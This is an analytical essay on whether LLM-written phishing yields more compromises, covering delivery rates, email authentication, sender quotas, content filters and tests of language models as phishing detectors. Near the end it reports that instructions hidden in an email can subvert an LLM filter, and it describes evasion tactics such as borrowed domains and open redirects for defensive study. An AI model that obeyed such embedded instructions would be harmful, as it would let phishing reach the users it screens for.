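# Why cheap AI-generated attacks may not produce more successful compromises

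## What an attack needs before it counts as a compromise

Phishing means sending messages, usually by email, that impersonate someone trustworthy to get the recipient to give up a login, make a payment or run malicious software. Attackers have long had to choose between generic phishing and spear phishing. Generic phishing sends everyone the same text, which costs almost nothing per recipient but fools few of them. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, which works better but takes time to research and write. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do that research and writing for a few cents a message, and many analysts have concluded that successful attacks will multiply.

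Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) argued in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* that automation cuts the cost of a phishing campaign by more than 95% while its success rate holds or rises. Because tailored messages would then cost no more than mass mailings, they expected attackers to send far more of them and phishing to "claim more victims than ever before". Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, judged in January 2024 that by 2026 AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks both more numerous and more damaging. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, made much the same judgement.

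AI makes attacks cheaper to write, which is expected to lead to more attacks and therefore more successes. That expectation assumes, though people seldom say so, that the share of attacks that succeed stays about the same as their number grows. If a thousand messages yield one stolen account, a million yield a thousand only if the later messages are as likely as the early ones to pass the mail filter and fool a reader. Long before language models, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research doubted that this happens by default. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, he asked why a script that finds dozens of victims in one day should find dozens more the next day, and the day after that.

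Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, put the cost of a researched, tailored email at about four cents. Their model of the attacker's profit multiplies the payoff by the chance of a click and by the chance that a click brings in money. It implicitly assumes that both chances stay the same however large the campaign is, so ten times the targets bring ten times the revenue. According to two footnotes, the large profits may hold only in the short run, and the analysis leaves out how people would adapt to more phishing.

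The NCSC stated a related assumption more openly, attaching the condition "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations" to its warning about critical systems. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven studies of how people might misuse AI models that anyone can download, and found a similar gap. The spear-phishing study among them, published by Julian Hazell in 2023, did not examine existing defences, although email and operating-system filters act on phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. The study therefore cannot show on its own how much risk the models add, though Kapoor and colleagues note that this does not make Hazell's analysis wrong.

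### From sending to theft

A fake password-reset email shows where an attack can fail. Posing as a company's IT desk, the attacker emails thousands of addresses, claims that the reader's password expires today, and links to a page for renewing it. Some addresses no longer exist. Mail providers reject other copies or file them as junk, often because of who sent them and where the link leads. The remaining copies reach inboxes.

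One recipient, a clerk in the accounts department, opens the link. This click does not yet give the attacker access to anything. The link leads to a copy of the company's login page. If the clerk notices the odd web address and closes the page, the attack ends. If she types in her password, the attacker tries it on the real login page, but may still fail if the company uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides the password, or if the clerk has second thoughts, rings the IT desk and changes the password within minutes. The attack becomes a compromise only when the attacker has working access to her account.

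The attacker then has to turn access into money, a step called the cash-out. The attacker reads the clerk's mail, finds an unpaid invoice and uses her real address to ask a colleague to send the payment to a new bank account. The colleague may phone the supplier to check, and the bank may stop or reverse the transfer. In a section headed "Access ≠ Dollars", Herley argued that this step is much harder than it looks.

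A spear-phishing version of the same email might name the clerk's manager and the payroll software she uses. It would probably get more clicks, but the attacker would still face the MFA prompt, the colleague's telephone call and the bank's controls. Some phishing doesn't need a login. If someone pays a false invoice, the attacker gets money without any compromise, so the payment isn't included in a count of compromises.

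### The chain as a formula

The stages up to access multiply:

**compromises = N × d × p × s**

Here *N* is the number of messages sent. The delivery rate *d* is the share that reach an inbox. The click rate *p* is the share of delivered messages whose link the recipient opens, and the access rate *s* is the share of clicks that give the attacker working access. When the outcome is money instead of access, *s* is replaced by the conversion rate *q*, the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker.

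The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | N | d | p | s | Compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 5% | 4% | 10% | 20 |
| Ten times the messages, all rates unchanged | 1,000,000 | 5% | 4% | 10% | 200 |
| Ten times the messages, delivery rate falls | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 4% | 10% | 20 |
| Original volume, click rate triples | 100,000 | 5% | 12% | 10% | 60 |

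The second row shows the case assumed in the volume argument. In the third row, mail providers have reacted to the flood, the delivery rate has dropped to a tenth of its earlier level, and the attacker's 900,000 extra messages have produced no additional compromises. Real cases can fall between these two or outside them. With a delivery rate of 2%, the larger campaign would yield 80 compromises, four times as many as before from ten times the messages. More volume raises the total whenever the combined success rate falls by a smaller factor than the volume grows, and the size of that fall can only be found by measuring it.

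Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured a chain of this kind in *Spamalytics*. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the criminals' websites. One campaign offered an electronic postcard and tried to get the reader to run a program, which in the criminals' version would have taken over the reader's computer. Storm sent this message to 83.7 million addresses. Mail servers accepted about 21.1 million copies, 3,827 people visited the site and 316 ran the program, or one for every 265,000 addresses. A second campaign with the same trick, timed for April Fool's Day, went to 40.1 million addresses and led 225 people to run the program.

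In both campaigns about 8.3% of visitors ran the program, so almost all of the loss came before anyone saw the page. Nobody could say how much of it was due to filters and how much to uninterested readers. A mail server may accept a message and then put it in the junk folder, and the researchers could not count how many messages reached inboxes across all providers. They could therefore measure only the product of *d* and *p*, and much of the evidence on phishing has the same limitation.

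Companies whose customers are the targets have the best view of the later stages. For *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a large financial firm and recorded 4.8 million visits by victims to phishing pages over a year. At least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. The fraud came on average 5.19 days after the visit, which leaves a bank some time to step in. The 7.42% is a rough floor for *s* at that firm in 2018 and 2019, and it is not negligible. A click is far from a compromise, but a campaign that collects enough clicks will produce some compromises.

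Most headline figures on AI and phishing measure *N*, or something close to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year* (February 2026) counted attacks, using data from the security company Cofense. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) also counted attacks, reporting that researchers at the security company Huntress had seen 1,380% more "device-code" phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. In device-code phishing, the victim approves a login on the attacker's device, which can get round MFA. The technique may therefore raise *s* as well, but a count of attempts doesn't measure that.

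The attacks in such a count also differ widely in how many people they affect. In Oest and colleagues' data, the largest tenth of attacks drew 89.13% of the victims, so the number of attacks could double with hardly any change in the number of people affected. Reports are also hard to compare because they count different things. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that some sources count complaints to the FBI and others count confirmed incidents and data breaches.

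### Volume, quality and labour

AI might change the number of attempts, the quality of each attempt, or the labour an attack needs after the first reply. Predictions about AI phishing often fail to distinguish between these changes, though each affects a different stage of an attack.

Herley called an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. Generic phishing was already scalable, but spear phishing was not, because each target took fresh research. A model that does the research for cents makes spear phishing scalable too. This is the new part of the argument about volume, and it is a stronger reason for worry than cheaper spam, since spam was already cheap. But Herley also listed the disadvantages that come with a scalable attack's reach. An attack on millions of people is hard to hide, alerts defenders, and draws in competitors who go after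 the same victims. Spear phishing in bulk may have the same disadvantages.

Better emails mainly raise the click rate. In the last row of the table, the attacker triples his compromises without sending any extra messages that a filter could catch. But emails that are cheap to write are not necessarily better. Francia and colleagues showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 American workers who knew that the messages were simulated. Details that fitted the reader's job made an email more convincing, while wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion. The participants only said what they would do with each message, which is weaker evidence than clicks in a real inbox.

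Detection can also improve as phishing messages become more persuasive. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models an attacker who needs just one person in an organisation to click and wants nobody to raise the alarm. Each extra message raises the chance of a click but also the chance of detection, so there is a best number to send. With a click rate of 30%, which the model assumes for an AI that writes as well as a human spear-phisher, the attacker's chance of getting in undetected peaks at about 84%, after nine messages. If software flags a quarter of the messages, the peak drops to 28%, after two messages, which is roughly the same as the peak for ordinary human phishing with weak detection. All the inputs are assumptions, so the percentages aren't predictions for a real company, but the model shows how a large gain in persuasion can disappear if detection improves at the same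 time.

Labour matters because much of the damage comes from manual work. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, a 2014 study of stolen Google accounts by Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, distinguished automated hijacking, which reaches millions of accounts and does little harm to them, from manual hijacking, which reaches a few thousand at most and does more harm. The manual hijackers were professional scammers who followed a strict playbook. If such a crew can work through only ten accounts a week, it earns about the same from 20 compromises as from 60, because its own time limits how many attacks succeed. Cheaper emails would not help this crew, but an AI agent that searches mailboxes and answers suspicious colleagues could help a great deal, even if *N* never changed. Axios reports that criminals have begun to automate entire attack workflows as well as the emails.

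Phishing is the natural test of the volume argument because it is the best-measured kind of attack. Researchers can send harmless imitations and count the clicks, while mail providers and banks can observe the stages before and after the click. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, counted clicks among 7,700 participants. Attacks on software go through similar stages. The attacker probes a set of systems, a share of them are reachable, a share of those still have the flaw, and the attack code gives working access to a share of those.

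The NCSC expects AI to increase the volume of attacks on systems that lack the latest security fixes. The success rate of these attacks depends largely on how fast owners install the fixes. Repeated attempts on a flaw achieve nothing once the owner has fixed it, and they may be unnecessary before then because the first attempt may succeed. The NCSC put the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation at days in 2025, and expected AI to shorten it further. When attacking software, an attacker may therefore benefit more from the speed AI provides than from the number of attempts.

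## How mail systems judge senders, domains and links

Before anyone reads a phishing email, a mail provider decides whether to accept it and which folder to put it in. Much of that decision depends on infrastructure metadata: the sending address, the age of the domain, the results of authentication checks, the destination of the links and the pattern of sending. A language model can make a clumsy password-reset email fluent without changing any of these.

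### One message, check by check

Microsoft's guide to Defender for Office 365, a filter for company email, lists the filter's checks in order. Suppose the accounts clerk's employer uses this filter and the fake password-reset email is on its way to her.

Mail providers first check the server that delivers the email. They score each network address and domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) on its past behaviour, and this score is called the sender's reputation. Microsoft refuses mail from addresses and domains with a known bad record, and it slows down any address that sends many messages in a short time. Microsoft says that attackers now get past these early blocks fairly easily and that the blocks stop less mail than they once did.

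Microsoft then checks whether the sender is allowed to use the domain in the From line, using three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Its filter also checks for impersonation that these standards miss. It flags a domain that differs from the company's own by one odd character. It tracks whom each employee usually writes to, so it can detect an email from a stranger using the name of the clerk's manager.

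Microsoft next checks the message's contents. It scans attachments and blocks messages that link to known malicious pages. If a link looks suspicious but isn't known to be malicious, the system opens it on an isolated machine and monitors what happens. In the first quarter of 2026, 78% of the email threats Microsoft detected relied on a link. Some filters at this stage also analyze the text, so better writing may help the attacker get past them.

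Mail systems keep checking messages after delivery. Microsoft rewrites links to pass through its own servers, which check the destination again when the recipient clicks. This second check is needed because some links look harmless at delivery and only later lead to a fake login page, as Microsoft noted in September 2026. Microsoft can also remove a message from mailboxes if it later learns that the message was phishing.

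In the formula for compromises, checks before delivery lower the delivery rate *d*. Removing a delivered message lowers the click rate *p*. Blocking a page when the clerk clicks the link lowers the access rate *s* instead, because the click has already happened. Counting the messages that reach inboxes therefore misses the filter's effect on *p* and *s*.

Better wording doesn't change the inputs to the checks on sender, domain and link. For example, it doesn't change the age of a week-old domain or whether a link leads to a known phishing page. It doesn't affect DKIM results either, even though the signature covers the text, because the sending server signs whatever the sender writes.

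Wording could indirectly affect a sender's reputation. Providers lower that reputation when recipients report the sender's mail as spam, and a more convincing email may draw fewer reports, so a good reputation might last longer. Better wording would not help a message whose domain or link already has a bad record. An AI agent could also register domains and run mail accounts for the attacker, which would change what providers evaluate. But that automates the infrastructure and has little to do with how cheap or good the text is.

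### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

Email's original design let anyone put any address in the From line. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a large study of SPF settings, describes the three standards that engineers have since added, starting with SPF in 2003. All three use records that a domain's owner publishes in the DNS, the internet's directory of names.

| Standard | How it works | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
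|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | The domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail | The message came from a listed server | SPF checks a technical return address, which can differ from the From line |
| DKIM | The sending server adds a cryptographic signature | Someone with the domain's key signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since | The signing domain can also differ from the From line |
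| DMARC | The domain's owner states what receivers should do with mail that fails | The domain in the From line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | Whether the sender is honest |

Together the standards work well against forgery if the owner of the forged domain enforces them. If the attacker writes the company's real domain in the From line, the message fails the checks. An owner with a strict DMARC policy asks the receiving server to reject such messages or put them in the junk folder. Many owners publish no policy, or only the weakest one, "none", and so request no action. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) measured 129 French maritime organisations in March 2026 and found that 29% had no DMARC record and 31% had the policy "none", so anyone could forge the domains of 60% of them. Valimail (2026), a company that sells DMARC services, reported that enforcement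 had levelled off at 42%.

Most phishers don't need to forge the sender's address. An attacker can register a domain that resembles the company's, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it, and pass all three checks because he owns the domain. *PiMRef* (2025), which presents a detector for spear phishing, found that only 10% of the emails in PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, forged the sender's address. The rest came from accounts or domains that the attackers controlled and imitated a trusted sender only in what the reader saw.

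Security companies' data show a similar but weaker pattern. Darktrace (2026) detected 32 million phishing emails among its customers in 2025, and 70% of them passed DMARC. Cloudflare (2026) reported that 46% of the emails it analysed failed DMARC. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* puts that sample at 450 million emails.

TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) compiled public Cloudflare data showing that about 89% of all mail passes DMARC, so Cloudflare's 46% figure is very unlikely to describe ordinary mail. That figure may come from a sample with far more malicious mail. If so, about half of the phishing would have passed DMARC, a smaller share than Darktrace found but still a large one.

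New domains have no record for a provider to judge. Darktrace counted more than 1.6 million phishing emails, about 5% of its total, that used new domains created for the purpose, and it warned that such domains weaken defences based on reputation. A provider can treat newness as a warning sign. Cloudflare lists domain age, along with the reputation of the network address, among the leading categories in its email detections.

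### Limits on bulk and new senders

Providers also limit how much a sender can send, which matters to the volume argument. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced rules for anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. The year before, Google had begun requiring some form of authentication from all senders, and the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users had fallen by 75%.

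The bulk-sender rules took effect in February 2024. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders must pass both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. Google counts mail from a domain and its subdomains together, and a domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Senders should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 complaints for every 5,000 messages that reach inboxes.

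Delivery gets worse as a sender's complaint rate rises, but a rate above 0.3% doesn't trigger an automatic block. The sender can't ask Google for help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Google treats missing authentication more harshly, by delaying messages, rejecting them or sending them to spam, and it has tightened enforcement since November 2025. Domains with no history of bulk sending face a faster timetable than established ones.

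These rules make phishers who send in bulk more likely to ruin the reputation of each domain they use, and if they spread the mail over many domains, each one starts without a good record. But the rules cover only personal Gmail accounts, so they would not protect the accounts clerk if her employer used Google's business service. They also accept a DMARC policy of "none", so a company can follow them and still leave its own domain open to forgery.

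Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays figures that Google gave to Forbes in 2024: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer such messages during 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good practice. These figures show that senders changed their settings, but they don't measure how much phishing stopped, because many unauthenticated messages came from honest businesses that had never set up the authentication standards, and a phisher with his own domain can also meet those standards.

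Microsoft limits senders on its own service, which attackers can use by signing up for an account. Its unit is the tenant, one organisation's subscription. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) set a daily quota of outside recipients for each tenant:

**quota = 500 × (number of paid email licences)^0.7 + 9,500**

Microsoft lets a tenant with one licence email up to 10,000 outside recipients a day and a tenant with 1,000 licences up to 72,446, so each extra licence adds less capacity than the last. Trial tenants got a flat 5,000. Once a tenant exceeds its quota, Microsoft blocks its mail to outside recipients until its total for the past 24 hours drops below the limit.

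Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas*, a customer notice dated 14 August 2026, announced a cut in the external recipient quota for trial tenants from 5,000 to 500. Under the change, new tenants get 10% of the normal quota for their first 30 days and 25% until day 60. Microsoft scheduled the change from mid-September to the end of November 2026. It cited fair use and protection against abuse as its reasons and didn't mention AI.

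An attacker using only trial accounts would now need 2,000 tenants to reach a million people in a day, up from 200 under the old limit. A newly created tenant with one licence can reach 1,000 people a day. Using AI to write the emails doesn't raise these limits, though attackers can use other services or an older account that already has its full allowance.

### A campaign with AI-written camouflage

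Microsoft published details of a campaign in which the attackers probably used AI. The campaign, which Microsoft detected on 18 August 2025, tried to steal passwords, mainly from American organisations. The emails came from a small business's hijacked account and looked like file-sharing notices. The attachment was named to look like a PDF but was an SVG, a type of image file that can also contain program code. Opening it sent the reader to a page with a fake security check. Microsoft expected a fake login page to follow, but it blocked the campaign before it could see one.

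The AI's apparent contribution was the code inside the attachment. The file contained an invisible business dashboard as a decoy, and the attackers had disguised the harmful instructions as a long string of business words. Microsoft's AI tool, Security Copilot, classified the code as probably written by a language model, based on its long descriptive names, needlessly elaborate structure and generic comments. This is an inference from style, and Microsoft itself said only that AI authorship was "likely".

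The disguise left the rest of the attack unchanged. The emails listed the same address as sender and recipient and hid the real targets in the blind-copy field. The attachment was an unusual file type with a misleading name, and it redirected to a domain Microsoft had already linked to phishing. The site there tracked and profiled visitors in ways common among phishers. The disguised code was itself suspicious, although Microsoft's system had never seen that particular disguise.

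This was one small campaign, and the account comes from Microsoft, which blocked it and sells the filter. A campaign that Microsoft missed could not have appeared in such a report. The case also provides little evidence about persuasive writing, since the attacker seems to have used AI on the attachment, and the email was an ordinary file-sharing notice. It does show in detail how an attacker can improve one part of an attack with AI and get caught by the parts he left alone. But an attacker could change those parts too. Microsoft would have had fewer clues if he had used a domain with no record and addressed the emails more normally.

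### How much unwanted mail gets past Gmail

Google says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day (Kumaran, 2023). If both figures count the same mail, at most about 15 million unwanted messages get through each day, or about two a year for each of the 2.5 billion Gmail users that Android Authority (2025) mentions.

No newer total replaces these numbers. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, its current page on Gmail's protections, repeats the 99.9% and says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14.4 billion a day. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reported the same percentage years before the 2023 announcement, when Google said 50–70% of the messages reaching Gmail were spam. A claim of "more than 99.9%" can hide large changes.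 Google could make the same claim if the true rate rose from 99.91% to 99.99%, even though the number of messages getting through would fall by a factor of nine.

The figure also mixes phishing with ordinary spam, which may be much easier to stop. If, for illustration, 1% of the 15 billion blocked messages were phishing and all of the 15 million that got through were phishing too, Gmail would stop 99.9% of unwanted mail but only about 91% of phishing. Google has since made the narrower claim, reported by Android Authority in September 2025, that Gmail blocks over 99.9% of phishing and malware. Neither Kumaran's post nor Google's current page explains how Google counts phishing that its filters miss.

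According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. This is evidence that fewer scams can reach inboxes even as more attackers use AI tools. But users can only report the scams they recognise, so the more convincing an email is, the less likely it is to be counted.

The block rate also varies from hour to hour. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at high rates for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Google (2026) traced the failure to a fault in one of its systems, which triggered a surge of automatic retries. Google put a warning banner on messages it had not scanned.

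The argument about volume depends on whether the share of messages that gets through falls as attackers send more, for example because heavy sending damages a sender's reputation. The 99.9% figure doesn't settle this, even if it is exactly right.

### Borrowed reputations

The best way to get past sender checks is to use someone else's account that already has a good record. The emails then carry valid signatures and come from the right servers and a domain that has existed for years.

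Estimates of how much phishing comes from hijacked accounts vary. The security company VIPRE found that 33% did in the first quarter of 2026, and that another 32% came from free email services, according to KnowBe4's *Most Phishing Attacks Abuse Trusted Services* (2026). KnowBe4, which sells security training and email protection, put the share from hijacked accounts at 52%, according to ITWeb's *Phishing report highlights rise of AI and legitimate platform hijacking*. Each company counts only the phishing its own products detect, so neither figure is a share of all phishing. Even by VIPRE's lower figure, a third of the attacks it counted came from senders with a legitimate history.

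Darktrace's *Out of character* describes such emails, which came from organisations that the recipients mostly knew and had dull subject lines about a new statement or a proposal. They all passed SPF, and some also passed DKIM and DMARC. Microsoft's filter gave them all a spam score of 1, which means it did not classify them as spam.

Attackers can also borrow a reputation for their links. In VIPRE's data, over 89% of phishing links abused a trusted site's address, often through an "open redirect", a page on a legitimate site that forwards visitors to any address contained in the link. Microsoft described a similar campaign in June 2026 that posed as ChatGPT, asked people to update their payment details and sent up to 100,000 emails in a day. The link led through a customer-management service, an Amazon tracking domain and a link shortener before it reached a page on what was probably a hacked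 shop website. A filter that checked only the first address would have found one belonging to a reputable company.

Cloudflare found attackers sending through Amazon SES and SendGrid, services that legitimate businesses use for bulk mail and that many filters trust. It also reported that when a company routes its incoming mail through an outside gateway, the company's own mail server may not check the original sender again, and may then treat a forged message as internal. Some phishing services sold by criminals advertise that every message will reach the inbox because they keep switching to network addresses with clean records, but Cloudflare doesn't report how well these services perform.

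Mail systems can still block messages from a hijacked account, as Microsoft did with the August 2025 campaign. Microsoft also watches for accounts that suddenly behave unusually, and can stop them from sending. For an attacker who can generate fluent text for a few cents a message, a trusted sender is likely to be harder to get than another email, and each hijacked account is usable only until the owner or the provider notices the hijacking.

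A successful attack can give attackers another trusted account to send from. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* reports that in 2025 attackers increasingly used one hijacked account to phish the victim's colleagues and business partners. If an accounts clerk gives up her password, the next fake invoice can come from her real address, and mail systems are more likely to deliver it than one from a newly registered domain.

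## What filters that read the message can and cannot catch

An email from a hijacked account can pass every check on its sender, so filters have to rely on its text, attachments and links. Language models threaten this content filtering most directly, because they can write a different, fluent email for every recipient at almost no cost.

### How a filter reads an email

Engineers train many content filters on emails that people have labelled as phishing or legitimate. The filter learns which words and structures, such as a deadline or a request to log in, are more common in phishing. It then scores each new email and acts on those that score above a threshold. It can catch a message that nobody has seen before, as long as the message resembles older phishing.

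Attackers don't need AI to interfere with filters that read the message. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails reported to an industry coalition between June 2025 and June 2026. One email had a button that appeared to read "Download SSA Document", but its code contained invisible digits between the letters, so a filter reading the code would have found broken words.

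Filters also compare new emails with known phishing. The simplest way is to calculate a fingerprint, a short code derived from the text. Identical texts have identical fingerprints, so after one recipient reports an email, the mail system can block every other copy. This causes very few false alarms, but changing one letter produces a different fingerprint.

A filter can allow for small changes by measuring how similar two messages are and treating close matches as one campaign. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, a 2026 review, suggests the Ratcliff algorithm for campaigns that use a single template. The algorithm doubles the number of matching characters and divides the result by the combined length of the two texts. Two password-reset emails of 400 characters each, with 380 in common, would score 2 × 380 / 800 = 0.95, so changing only the recipient's name wouldn't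 hide the connection.

### What changes when every email is different

Suppose an attacker sends the fake password-reset email to 1,000 people at the accounts clerk's company. If the copies are identical, one employee's report lets the filter identify the other 999. But if a language model has rewritten the email for each person, the reported email's fingerprint matches none of the others. Two versions might share only 120 of their 400 characters, for a similarity score of 0.30. A threshold low enough to match them would also group legitimate emails about passwords, so the filter has to judge each email separately.

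Exact matching may have been of limited use even before this. Park and colleagues started with 3.8 million reported emails, and 76% remained after they removed incomplete emails and those with identical contents. Exact copies therefore made up less than a quarter of the reports, though filters may have stopped many copies before anyone could report them. Some of the remaining emails were very similar. For example, many extortion emails had subject lines that differed only in punctuation. Similarity matching can still catch such small variations, so language models are likely to weaken it more than they weaken exact matching.

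Emails can still be connected after their text is rewritten. All 1,000 may arrive within an hour and link to the same website. *EPhishCADE* (2025), which presents a method for finding phishing campaigns, describes earlier research that grouped emails by time, subject, attachment, sender, recipient and link as well as by their text. Other researchers grouped phishing websites that shared many identical files or had a similar page structure, since attackers often build them from the same templates.

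Attackers vary their links too, but often reuse the infrastructure behind them. The security company Cofense found that 76% of the initial links it saw in 2025 appeared only once among its customers, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*. Yet 94% of those links used infrastructure that Cofense already knew. A list of known bad links would have missed most of them, but a filter that also checked the infrastructure could have recognised it.

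Some phishing emails have no link. In Park and colleagues' data, 73% of emails asked the reader to open a link, but 18% asked only for something else, such as a phone call, a reply or a cryptocurrency payment. Criminals reused cryptocurrency addresses heavily, and one address appeared in 465 distinct emails. Phone numbers varied much more. PDF attachments contained 44,344 different numbers, and the ten most common appeared in only 11% of the PDFs that contained a number. An email that only asks for a reply gives a filter even less to check.

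A filter that reads only an email's text can also miss a request made in an attachment. Among emails with a PDF attached, 79% had a request in the PDF that wasn't in the text. But the PDFs were similar in meaning, and 65% of them impersonated a company, presented an invoice or payment, and asked the reader to make contact outside email, usually by phone. Park and colleagues suggest that filters look for such combinations.

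Language models make this kind of grouping practical. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to sort their emails, and it correctly identified the requested action in 99% of a hand-labelled sample. Defenders can therefore use models to group emails by meaning, even when attackers use models to avoid grouping by wording.

### The filter that flagged one email in 3,949

Czybik and colleagues ran a phishing experiment at a German university and report that the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails.

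This figure can't come from the main experiment, because the university had put the sending server on an allow-list so the filter wouldn't interfere. The emails must have gone through the filter in a separate test. Czybik and colleagues don't say whether they sent the emails again without the allow-list or ran saved copies through the filter. The number 3,949 also doesn't match any of the group sizes they give for the experiment.

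If the filter received only the text of the emails, its checks on senders played no part. If the test used the original server and links, it was checking senders and websites that had done nothing malicious. The links in the experiment led to a page about phishing training, so a filter that opened them would have found no fake login form. The result is therefore good evidence that the wording didn't get the emails flagged, but weak evidence about how many would get through in a real attack.

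Czybik and colleagues attribute the result to how human the emails seemed, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote them. If they are right, a careful human writer could also have got past the filter. The model's advantage was that it could write thousands of such emails.

The researchers add that the sender names could have exposed the campaign. For each email, the model chose a sender from a list of 12 invented people, so each name appeared on an average of about 276 of the experiment's 3,310 AI-written spear-phishing emails. A filter could have detected a few strangers each writing to hundreds of employees, even though every text was different. A real attacker could easily invent more names, but would also need more domains or accounts to avoid a similar pattern in the sending addresses.

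Heiding and colleagues offer a smaller but clearer test, because their emails had to pass ordinary commercial filters without an allow-list. In trial runs, the filters blocked several old phishing texts from an online archive, and the failure notices pointed to the content rather than the sending server. The filters didn't block any of the AI-written emails. This suggests that better text can raise the delivery rate when the sender has a clean record. But the researchers sent only 51 AI-written emails, in batches of ten, and had first used their domains for harmless mail to build a normal history, so the test doesn't show what would happen to thousands of emails from the same attacker.

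### Whether AI-written phishing is harder to detect

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-written phishing, tested ten existing detectors, five from universities and five from industry. It scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on AI-written messages than on human-written ones. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, fell from 0.45 to 0.31, and SecureNet, the best detector on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two kinds of messages came from different collections, so AI may not explain the whole drop.

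Chen and colleagues also compared three ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages, which removes that problem. The method changed what the detectors caught, but not always in the same direction. The detector ScamLLM scored 0.57 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms, but only 0.01 when a language model could rewrite more freely. SpamAssassin's score rose from 0.23 to 0.42 on the freer versions.

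The freely rewritten messages that the two best detectors missed were much less likely than the others to mention logins or accounts, or to ask for information. The attacker wanted the same thing but expressed it less openly. A detector trained on obvious requests can miss such messages, while one that identifies what the attacker wants the reader to do may still catch them.

Chen and colleagues gave these detectors mainly text and didn't retrain them for the test. A large mail provider can update its filters and combine the text with evidence about the sender and link. The results show that a detector's success on old phishing is a poor guide to its success on AI-written phishing, but they don't establish how well Gmail's or Microsoft's filters perform.

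### Language models as filters

Heiding and colleagues tested whether language models could detect phishing. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked it to rate how suspicious each one was from 0 to 100. With 50 as the threshold, Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. It caught all 301 AI-written phishing emails, and the ten it missed were ordinary phishing from existing collections.

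The absence of false alarms means little, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. The phishing emails were also less varied than their number suggests, because models wrote 250 of them from the same prompt template, addressed to invented people. Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, so it was not relying on the wording alone.

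OpenAI's GPT-4o did far worse on the same emails. It caught 69% of the ordinary phishing but only 15% of the AI-written emails from the researchers' experiment and 2% of those that Claude wrote to invented people. It also wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy above 90% in tests of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. It also reports that attackers could exploit such detectors by writing in several languages or by hiding instructions to the model in the email. Older filters don't have this second weakness, because they don't interpret the text they examine as instructions.

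*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models with ten sets of instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, missed fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they stressed efficiency. Models instructed to look for specific warning signs caught up to 93.7% of the phishing emails, with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%.

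The main warning sign in those instructions was a mismatch between the sender's domain and the link's domain. An attacker can avoid it by registering one domain and using it for both, which reduced the number of attacks the detectors caught by up to half in Litvak's tests. The false-alarm rate would probably also be higher on real mail, because the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate test emails, whereas real companies routinely link to outside services for meetings and shared documents. Newer models may do better, but they would still need outside information, such as a domain's age, to judge a well-written email whose sender and link domains match.

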